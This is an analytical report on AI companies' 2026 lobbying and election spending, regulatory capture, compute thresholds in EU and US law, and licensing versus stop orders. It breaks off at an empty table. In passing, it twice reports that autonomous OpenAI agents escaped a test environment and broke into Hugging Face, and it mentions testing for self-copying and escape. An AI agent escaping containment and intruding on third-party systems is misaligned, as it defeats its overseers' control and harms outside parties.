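Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each reported record quarterly spending on federal lobbying for July to September 2026. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Anthropic had reported at least $50,000 for the same quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby. Adding the half-year totals in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) brings Anthropic's spending for the first nine months of 2026 to about $5.6 million and OpenAI's to about $3.8 million.

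Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, and Meta was already spending $5.1 million a quarter in late 2023. Their budgets also cover privacy, competition and children's safety, so nobody can tell from the totals how much they spent on AI.

Anthropic's filings listed export controls on chips, children's online safety and electricity costs for data centres. OpenAI's listed cybersecurity testing of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects joint lobbying, would not cover this information sharing.

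A lobbying filing doesn't show whether a company supported or opposed a bill, and a large budget doesn't prove success, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Personal access may matter more than money. Lau and colleagues recount how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, built a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia spent about $6 million on lobbying in all of 2025, which is very little compared with the value of the Chinese market.

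### Money in the 2026 elections

Election spending was much larger. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants one light set of federal rules in place of state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Public First, a network that favours stricter rules, started a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic has given $40 million to the network's non-profit arm, Public First Action, which is half of what the non-profit has raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

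Both companies say they are independent of these groups. The OpenAI-linked money came from its president and its investors, though the Los Angeles Times cites reports that the company's global policy chief helped conceive Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic gave on condition that none of its money be spent on elections. But a gift that pays for a group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the network. Neither side is fully open about its funds. Public First has taken millions from donors it does not name, and Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a watchdog's allegation that this routing broke disclosure rules.

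Meta set up its own committees. One of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" for state-level candidates, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). An online tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), recorded $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees up to June 22. The table combines these figures with the amount Leading the Future raised, from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the post-election count from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

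| Network | Raised or pledged | Spent | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $140 million by April 2026, by its own account | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | $80 million by its non-profit arm | More than $63 million, by its own account | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Meta's committees | "Tens of millions" pledged by one committee | $1.9 million tracked by June 22 | Focused on state races, outside these counts |

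Win rates of 85 and 59 per cent mostly reflect which races each network chose. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In the primaries, 25 of its first 28 candidates had won and one had lost when CNBC counted. But by Gage's count, it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The Democrats Public First backed won, while most of its Republicans lost. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so party probably explains more of these results than AI money does.

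The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him. Public First spent almost twice as much, $15 million, to help him, but he lost to Micah Lasher, which suggests that these groups can't simply buy a seat. The attack may have helped Bores at first. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that he had been far from the lead when Leading the Future singled him out. After the primary, Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI's employees.

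Candidates don't always support the policies of the groups that help elect them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation that the group's funders oppose. The group may still get what it wants from Congress, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats.

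AI-focused super PACs that favour stricter rules reported $44.4 million in independent expenditures, against $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side, according to Gage's tally of federal records. That contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The candidates Public First helped into Congress include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the architects of AI laws in California and Colorado. Whether people see that help as a public service or an investment depends on whether they support regulation and whether they think Anthropic wants those laws for commercial reasons.

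### A test for capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a test for regulatory capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection they edited. Anyone alleging capture should first say what public interest the rule ought to serve, in terms specific enough for others to dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry sought this shift and was effective enough to have plausibly caused it. The test excludes bad rules that legislators devised on their own and good rules that companies lobbied heavily for.

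Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Carpenter calls the loosening kind "corrosive", and most of the 17 experts feared this kind.

The public interest is hard to define. The 17 interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation, including competitiveness, legal certainty and preventing harm, which came up in 15 interviews. Someone who cares most about low-cost innovation will see capture in a law that someone worried about catastrophe considers too weak. A fair comparison of two companies has to judge both against the same goal, such as reducing the risk of catastrophic harm without needlessly shutting out new developers.

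OpenAI holds that only the federal government should regulate AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company would gain from this, since complying with one set of rules costs less than complying with several, and a federal law that replaced state laws could also be weaker. But the state laws still stand, and without a change in policy there is no capture, however hard anyone lobbied. If Congress replaces the state laws with something weaker, anyone alleging capture will still have to separate OpenAI's influence from that of Andreessen, Horowitz and a White House that wanted the same thing. Drafts and meeting records showing that OpenAI's requests became statutory text would be good evidence.

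Anthropic supports the California and New York laws. California had no comparable duties on frontier developers before its law, so the law moved policy towards preventing harm, at least on paper. The $500 million revenue threshold spares new developers the heaviest duties. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the law keeps out capable competitors without making anyone safer, or that it took the place of something better. It is also doubtful that Anthropic's support brought about the California law. The legislature had already passed a stricter bill by Wiener in 2024, which the governor vetoed, so it did not need Anthropic to persuade it that a law was necessary.

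New York is a harder case. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing "high-risk models", while the amended text relies on published frameworks and incident reports, as California's law does. If the goal is to prevent catastrophe, that change looks like a step away from the public interest. Leading the Future had campaigned against the bill and its sponsor, and Anthropic supported having a law. Neither fact shows who asked Governor Hochul for the softer text, and accusing any company would require knowing that.

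### David Sacks's charge against Anthropic

The best-known accusation of capture in AI policy came in October 2025 from David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay arguing that people were right to fear the AI systems companies were building. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He said the company was chiefly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

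There is a reasonable case for the charge. Warnings of catastrophe create demand for rules, and the rules that followed require documents that Anthropic already publishes. Each additional state law adds a fixed cost, which large companies bear more easily than small ones. The former congressional staffer in the interview study said a large company may want to turn its existing practice into law, so that it avoids further spending while its competitors have to catch up. Since Sacks wrote, Anthropic has given $40 million to a group that campaigns for stricter rules.

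Amodei answered a week later that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had backed California's law because Congress had not produced one. He pointed to the law's exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is the better argument, because it removes the main burden from most of the companies Sacks said he was defending. The point about customers is weaker. Start-ups that build products on Claude are not the ones that might train a competitor to it, so Anthropic could lose by harming the first group and still gain by harming the second. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic out of concern about safety, before it had a product to protect, which gives its case some support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial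 Intelligence* (2025) also supports it, despite being hostile to a central AI regulator. It finds that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often exploited existing rules.

Whether Anthropic was spreading fear or giving fair warning depends on whether the danger is real. The danger became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident makes "fear-mongering" a poor description of a warning that AI systems might behave dangerously, though it doesn't show that state disclosure laws are the right remedy.

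Those who accuse others of capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including those from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that provided much of Leading the Future's money. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies called Sacks a representative of Big Tech. These interests don't make Sacks's charge false. On the evidence so far, he identified a company that had both a motive and influence, but he did not show that the laws it supported had moved policy against the public interest.

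### Whether companies should help to write the rules

Some critics object to the developers' role whatever the developers' motives. Officials who know they lack expertise in AI mostly get it from the dominant companies, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes as "not disinterested". These companies can choose what to reveal, and one interviewee complained that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. They can also keep the debate on technical details, which they know best. The former congressional staffer compared this to debating strategy with the military, which has all the statistics and can always produce more. Another expert warned that the framing is already fixed by the time a public draft appears.

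Defenders of the companies' role reply that governments can't regulate what they don't understand, and that developers run the models, see the failures first and know which tests are feasible. A legislature that refused to consult them might demand a measurement nobody can make, or miss a danger only their engineers had noticed. Wei and colleagues accept much of this, calling some industry participation inevitable and desirable, especially where it gives regulators technical knowledge. The former staffer recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former government officials who had worked on cybercrime. Their evidence included both useful information and points that served the company, and legislators had to tell them apart.

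The study puts most weight on building expertise outside the companies, so that officials have someone else to ask. It recommends full funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal body that develops technical standards), public computing resources for academics, and non-industry money for universities, think tanks and auditors. It also recommends independent review of proposed rules and giving civil society groups access before a rule is drafted. Mandatory reporting would let regulators check what companies tell them. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure of lobbying would be enough by itself, and many thought it almost impossible to prevent deference to admired executives by law.

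Some of these remedies conflict. Consultation slows rule-making in a field that changes within months. Stricter limits on moving between government and industry would make it harder to use public office for private gain, but would also deter the engineers regulators most need to hire. Wei and colleagues suggest higher salaries and better working conditions for regulators, though few public bodies could match what a frontier developer pays.

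## Where compute thresholds are drawn

The European Union's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. American laws start at 10²⁶, ten times higher. A developer whose largest model falls between those figures must assess and reduce systemic risks under EU rules, but has no duties under California's or New York's frontier law. Developers therefore have reason to care about the number, which operations count towards it, and who can change it later.

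### Estimating training compute

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns from text cut into tokens, each about as long as a short word. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximate formula for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the model.

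Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one.

Training compute depends as much on the amount of data as on the size of the model. One of the Commission's worked examples has only 600 million parameters, but training it took 1.3 × 10²³ operations because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Training a model six times as large took 7.5 × 10²² operations because it used only 3.3 trillion tokens.

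A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s at half their peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ might therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

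### Where the two numbers came from

AI companies were early supporters of compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) cites two proposals from May 2023. OpenAI suggested starting with a threshold based on capability or on resources such as compute, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today". That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first compute threshold, requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but American legislators kept using the number.

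EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute in December 2023. Hacker (2023), a legal scholar, called that threshold too high because, to his knowledge, only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two other models had passed it.

Neither threshold is known to be the point at which models become dangerous. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no machine-learning research had found models above 10²⁶ particularly likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, defended the figure as a rough way to identify the generation of models after GPT-4.

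California's SB 1047 originally used only a compute threshold. Critics objected that computing would get cheaper and ordinary models would eventually pass the threshold, so its sponsors limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million. California's later law, SB 53, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but used the developer's revenue instead of the model's cost to decide who has the heavier duties. New York switched to the same compute and revenue tests in 2026, and Utah's HB 286, which failed that year, also used the 10²⁶ threshold.

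| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Financial condition for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Over 10²⁶ | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Over 10²⁵ | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ | Compute for the model cost over $100 million |
| SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year |
| RAISE Act, as first signed (2025) | Over 10²⁶, or distilled from such a model | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models |
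| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced (2026) | Over 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Anthropic's proposal (2026) | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development |

### Revenue, cost and spending

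A financial condition keeps heavy duties off companies that could not easily afford them, but its effect depends heavily on which money the law counts. In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wanted to follow the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law counts the revenue of the developer and of every company that controls it or shares an owner with it. An independent start-up can therefore count as small even if it has raised billions from investors, while a laboratory inside a large corporation can't.

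New York's original test was harder on that start-up because it counted spending on compute. Cooley describes the state's switch to California's revenue test, which fits a wider pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The federal bill moved the other way. The June 2026 draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It also set a revenue minimum for ordinary frontier developers, which the state laws don't have, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. The July text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), cut the revenue figure for large developers to $50 million over three years and added the spending condition.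 It defines very large developers as those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. In the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Franklin said that tying coverage to research spending would spare start-ups. The July text would spare start-ups that spend little, but would cover some that the June draft left out.

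Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) counts only revenue from AI, adjusted for inflation, and offers research spending as an alternative test. Two invented companies, a start-up and a retailer, show how much these definitions differ. Each has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The start-up has spent $2 billion on AI, spread evenly over three years, and earned $60 million in total. The retailer earns $50 billion a year from its shops and has spent $400 million on AI altogether.

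| Company | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Not covered |
| Retailer | Heavier duties | Lighter duties | Not covered |

Anthropic's proposal is narrower than either text for these two companies. It is broader for a rich developer whose largest model falls between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, since that developer would have no duties under the other two texts. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting" the $500 million revenue threshold. WIRED replied that a handful of promising start-ups arguably could, since a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Both can be right if Fernandez meant small companies and WIRED meant young ones.

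### Which developers each threshold catches

The EU's threshold has no revenue condition, so growing training runs have widened its reach more than that of the American laws. When negotiators chose 10²⁵, it covered a few American models. France and Germany had worried that regulation would destroy European competitors such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but Fortune (2023) reported that Mistral would probably not have to meet the new controls at first. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). With that many models above it, the threshold would no longer separate the leading companies from those well behind them.

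Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters so that anyone can download and run it. The EU exempts many of these models from its documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 is not exempt. California's law has no separate exemption for open weights and treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it.

The EU rules also cover Chinese developers that offer a model in Europe, even for free, but many can stay below the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its open-weight V3 model in December 2024 and reported results comparable to leading American models. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, so the formula should count only those 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of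 the American one. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, earns far more than $500 million a year, but its revenue makes no difference under California's law as long as all its models stay below 10²⁶ operations.

### What counts as training

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act count compute from the original training run, any later fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Including the later stages matters more than it did in the early debates, when people assumed that about 99 per cent of a model's training compute went into the first stage, learning to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report later estimates that 10 to 20 per cent goes into the stages after it.

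The EU has more detailed counting rules, though they are guidance and don't bind the courts. A developer that uses one model to write training text for another must count the compute used to write that text, including any text it throws away, unless the text is publicly accessible. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations on its main run and 3 × 10²⁴ on writing the text. Keeping the text private brings its total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, while publishing the text leaves the total at 8 × 10²⁴, which is under.

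Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not count toward the threshold, so thorough testing doesn't push a model over it. The FRONTIER Act gives developers less incentive to test, because its spending condition includes money spent on security and evaluation. A developer spending just under $1 billion could become a large developer by hiring more people to test its models.

Distillation is the biggest gap in compute thresholds. A developer trains a small student model on the outputs of a large parent model, and the student can acquire much of the parent's ability with far less compute. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent from the student's total. New York's first version closed part of the gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the developer spent at least $5 million on the work, as DWT describes, but the amendment removed that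 clause. Anthropic doesn't propose such a clause either, although it asks for channels through which developers can report rivals that distil their models without permission. It also suggests adding a capability threshold later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

Companies that modify other people's models also need to know whether they inherit the duties. In the EU, a company becomes the provider of a model it modifies if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Commission expects few modifications to be so large, but lawyers writing in Technology's Legal Edge had seen much smaller ones quickly change what a model could do (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose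 AI models*, 2025). SB 1047 would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 has no separate threshold for modifications. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. This definition appears to protect a small company that only adjusts someone else's model.

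No threshold counts the compute a model uses after training, when it answers questions. This omission matters because OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers when it had more time to work on a problem. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Counting all of this compute would not be a good solution, since any popular model would eventually pass 10²⁶ operations just by answering simple questions.

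### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers use more compute each year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models unless it is raised. Training methods also improve, so a new model can match an older regulated one with less compute and stay below the threshold, which would have to be lowered to cover it.

If a developer's largest training run uses C operations and grows by a factor of g each year, the time until it passes a threshold T is:

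years = log(T / C) / log(g)

If g is 4, each developer's training runs grow tenfold in compute in about 20 months, so a legislature that sets the threshold at 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁵ delays coverage of each developer by that long. The table also assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. Both rates are illustrative, and the table starts the leading developer at 10²⁶.

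| Year | Leader's largest run | Run of a developer two years behind | Compute needed to match the leader's model from year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

The developer two years behind the leader passes the European threshold of 10²⁵ after about four months and reaches the American threshold of 10²⁶ after two years, but it never catches up. After the first few months, anyone who adopts the latest methods can match the leader's original model without passing 10²⁶, and by the third year they can do so without passing 10²⁵.

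The right correction therefore depends on the threshold's purpose. A legislature that wants to cover only the companies at the frontier must multiply the threshold by four every year, while one that wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability must divide it by three. SB 53 mostly has the first aim, since it calls for definitions that keep up with the frontier, but the legislature acknowledges in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and require another law.

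Keeping the compute threshold fixed while training runs grow favours the leaders. They already comply, so they pay nothing extra, while competitors that cross the threshold take on fixed compliance costs for the first time. In the United States the revenue condition limits this effect, but the EU has none. Better training methods help efficient newcomers most, including companies that distil a leader's model. A leader can also release a small, capable model below the threshold, but it usually remains regulated because it has other models above it.

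### Who can move the threshold

The European Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of Parliament, and can designate an individual model below it as having systemic risk. A provider above the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission will not accept that the provider's precautions have made the model safe. The duties continue while the Commission decides. Companies that fall behind the leaders can therefore avoid these duties, but only if each proves its own case.

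France asked the Commission to update the threshold before the duties began in August 2025 (Bertuzzi and Comte, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, 2025). It presumably wanted a higher threshold, given its earlier concern for Mistral. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold as a priority for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April 2026, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and national governments had urged one. The EU's Omnibus law that summer delayed other parts of the AI Act but not the general-purpose rules (National Law Review).

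California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consult industry, academics and open-source developers, and consider whether a company can tell in advance whether the law will cover it and whether outsiders can check. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements, but the 10²⁶ figure is in the statute.

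The FRONTIER Act would let an Under Secretary of Commerce raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. The bill directs the official to cover every model that presents a catastrophic risk and to account for advances in efficiency. Those advances are the main reason to lower a compute threshold, so the official could find that dangerous models fell below the threshold and be unable to cover them without a new law. Developers just above a threshold would have a strong reason to ask for an increase. The leading companies would gain nothing from a higher compute threshold, because their models would still exceed it, but some might gain from higher revenue and spending thresholds for very large developers.

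### What developers asked for

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* calls regulating foundation models one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied topics in the EU's final negotiations. Most of that dispute was about whether to regulate them at all. The final text regulates them but reserves the heaviest duties for models with systemic risk. Mistral did not get the exemption it had lobbied for, but with the threshold set at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, it probably got much of the same benefit for a while. GPT-4 was over the threshold, although OpenAI avoided the high-risk label it had argued against.

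The Commission later raised a different threshold, the one at which a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) reports that the Commission's 2025 working paper proposed 10²² operations. The final guidelines use 10²³. The Commission explained that several of its smaller examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which the Act was not meant to cover. The change did not help OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whose main models were far larger.

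OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for a US federal law in June 2026, while Obernolte and Trahan were circulating their draft. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's came out on June 2, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic asked for a compute threshold of 10²⁵, and its essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei, uses the same scope. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, kept the threshold at 10²⁶. It included a spending condition, as Anthropic had proposed, but required companies to meet both a spending and a revenue condition, where Anthropic would have accepted either. The spending condition may not have come from Anthropic, since Ball and Ramakrishnan had recommended one a year earlier.

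Anthropic's request is hard to explain as an attempt to escape regulation, because every version covers the company. The request would extend the rules to rivals with models between the two thresholds, which Anthropic could want for commercial reasons or out of sincere concern about dangerous models that need less compute. Google and Meta have little reason to ask for a higher revenue threshold, since each earns $500 million in about a day. They have more to gain from how a law counts compute, especially Meta if it publishes open-weight models. These interests don't show what either company asked for in private.

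### Regulating companies instead of models

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, he and Ramakrishnan proposed replacing the compute threshold with a test based on the company, such as its annual spending on AI research or on compute. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change too quickly for rules about each one. A company that met the test would have duties covering all its work, including duties to address dangers not tied to any single model, such as the theft of a new training method or sabotage by an employee.

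Much of their argument concerns how hard it is to define training compute. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, should the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all that use count as training? The hardest case is AI that does research. A regulated model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the successor is regulated because of where its design came from. States might decide differently, so the same model could be regulated in one state but not another. Companies would also have an incentive to keep their models just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit training runs to catch them.

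Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a rough measure is good enough to decide which models need a closer look. Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute is objective, that developers can estimate it before training, and that others can verify it afterwards. They agree that it does not measure risk precisely, so they would use the threshold as a filter and update it regularly. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably pass today's thresholds anyway. They worry more about covering too many models, which would waste the attention of regulators who have few technical staff.

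Spending thresholds are also hard to define. A carmaker could spend $1 billion on self-driving software without training a general-purpose model, so a law based on spending alone would have to define which kinds of AI research count. Companies might move work to a partner or relabel it, and private companies don't normally publish their research budgets. The FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent some of this by counting affiliates' spending and ignoring how a company classifies the expense in its accounts. A fixed dollar amount also goes out of date as training gets more expensive.

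The more serious objection is that a company-based test misses small developers with dangerous models. If a company distilled a leader's model for $5 million, its spending would be too low for a company-based law and its training compute too low for a model-based one. New York's original distillation clause could have covered such a model, though the heavier duties would still have depended on how much its developer had spent on compute. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal combine a compute test with a spending test, which keeps out carmakers and small start-ups. But the heavier duties apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, so the company with the distilled model would still be exempt from them.

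## Licences and orders to stop a model

A law can require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, or it can let them release models without one and give the government power to stop a dangerous model later. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing in 2023. The leading bills of 2026 take the second approach, and Anthropic drafted one of them.

### What developers have said about licensing

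Sam Altman made the best-known request for licensing on May 16, 2023, in testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Asked what rules he would write, he said he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also proposed audits by independent experts, and safety standards that included tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He wanted to spare smaller start-ups and open-source projects. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed at the same hearing, telling senators to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

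Nine days later Microsoft published its own plan, which would license both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft owns many of them, so the data-centre licence could have given it an advantage over a developer that wanted to build its own data centres.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues in July 2023, made the most detailed early case for licensing. Its two dozen authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as researchers at universities and policy institutes. They proposed that governments set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards. One option for enforcement was to require a licence to release a model or, more strictly, to train it. They acknowledged that the rules could burden innovation and that industry might capture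 the regulator.

Altman had changed his position by May 8, 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. The change doesn't fit well with the theory that OpenAI wanted licensing to keep competitors out, because it had more competitors to fear in 2025 than in 2023. xAI had begun releasing models, and DeepSeek had come close to the best American ones. But OpenAI's commercial interest may have changed, since an American licence might have delayed it while doing little to slow Chinese developers. The politics had changed too, because the Trump administration had revoked Biden's AI order and was looking for rules to remove.

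In its June 2026 federal blueprint, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", which Khan describes as writing recent and pending state laws into federal law. On September 9, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Rules can be mandatory without requiring licences. California's law is mandatory, but a developer that has published its framework and reports doesn't need the state's permission to release a model.

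In June 2026, Anthropic asked for independent testing and for legal authority to "block or delay deployments" that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). Under this proposal, too, developers could normally release a model without a licence.

### How a licence changes competition

A licence is most useful when a release cannot be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and an order to the developer will not remove the copies. A licensing agency could test the model before it is released, and the developer would have to show that it was safe enough, whereas a stop order requires the government to show that the model is dangerous.

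Licensing makes it harder for new companies to compete, because companies with products already on sale can wait for approval much more easily. Suppose approval takes six months. An incumbent that earns $1 billion a month from its older models keeps earning it. An entrant that spends $50 million a month and has nothing to sell spends $300 million before it can make its first sale. Requiring incumbents to seek approval for their existing models would narrow the gap. Exempting companies below the frontier would help them only until they caught up and began to threaten the leaders.

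Licensing also hurts the incumbent, because its newest model sits idle while unlicensed competitors, including foreign ones, improve theirs. Licensing therefore favours incumbents mainly over new companies that need the same licence. That advantage can be very large when the licensing body also sees its job as protecting existing firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, admitted no new trunk airline in forty years.

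### Three drafts for stopping a model

In the second half of 2026, Congress considered three main designs for a government power to stop AI models. They differ most in whether the government must convince a judge before it can stop a model.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
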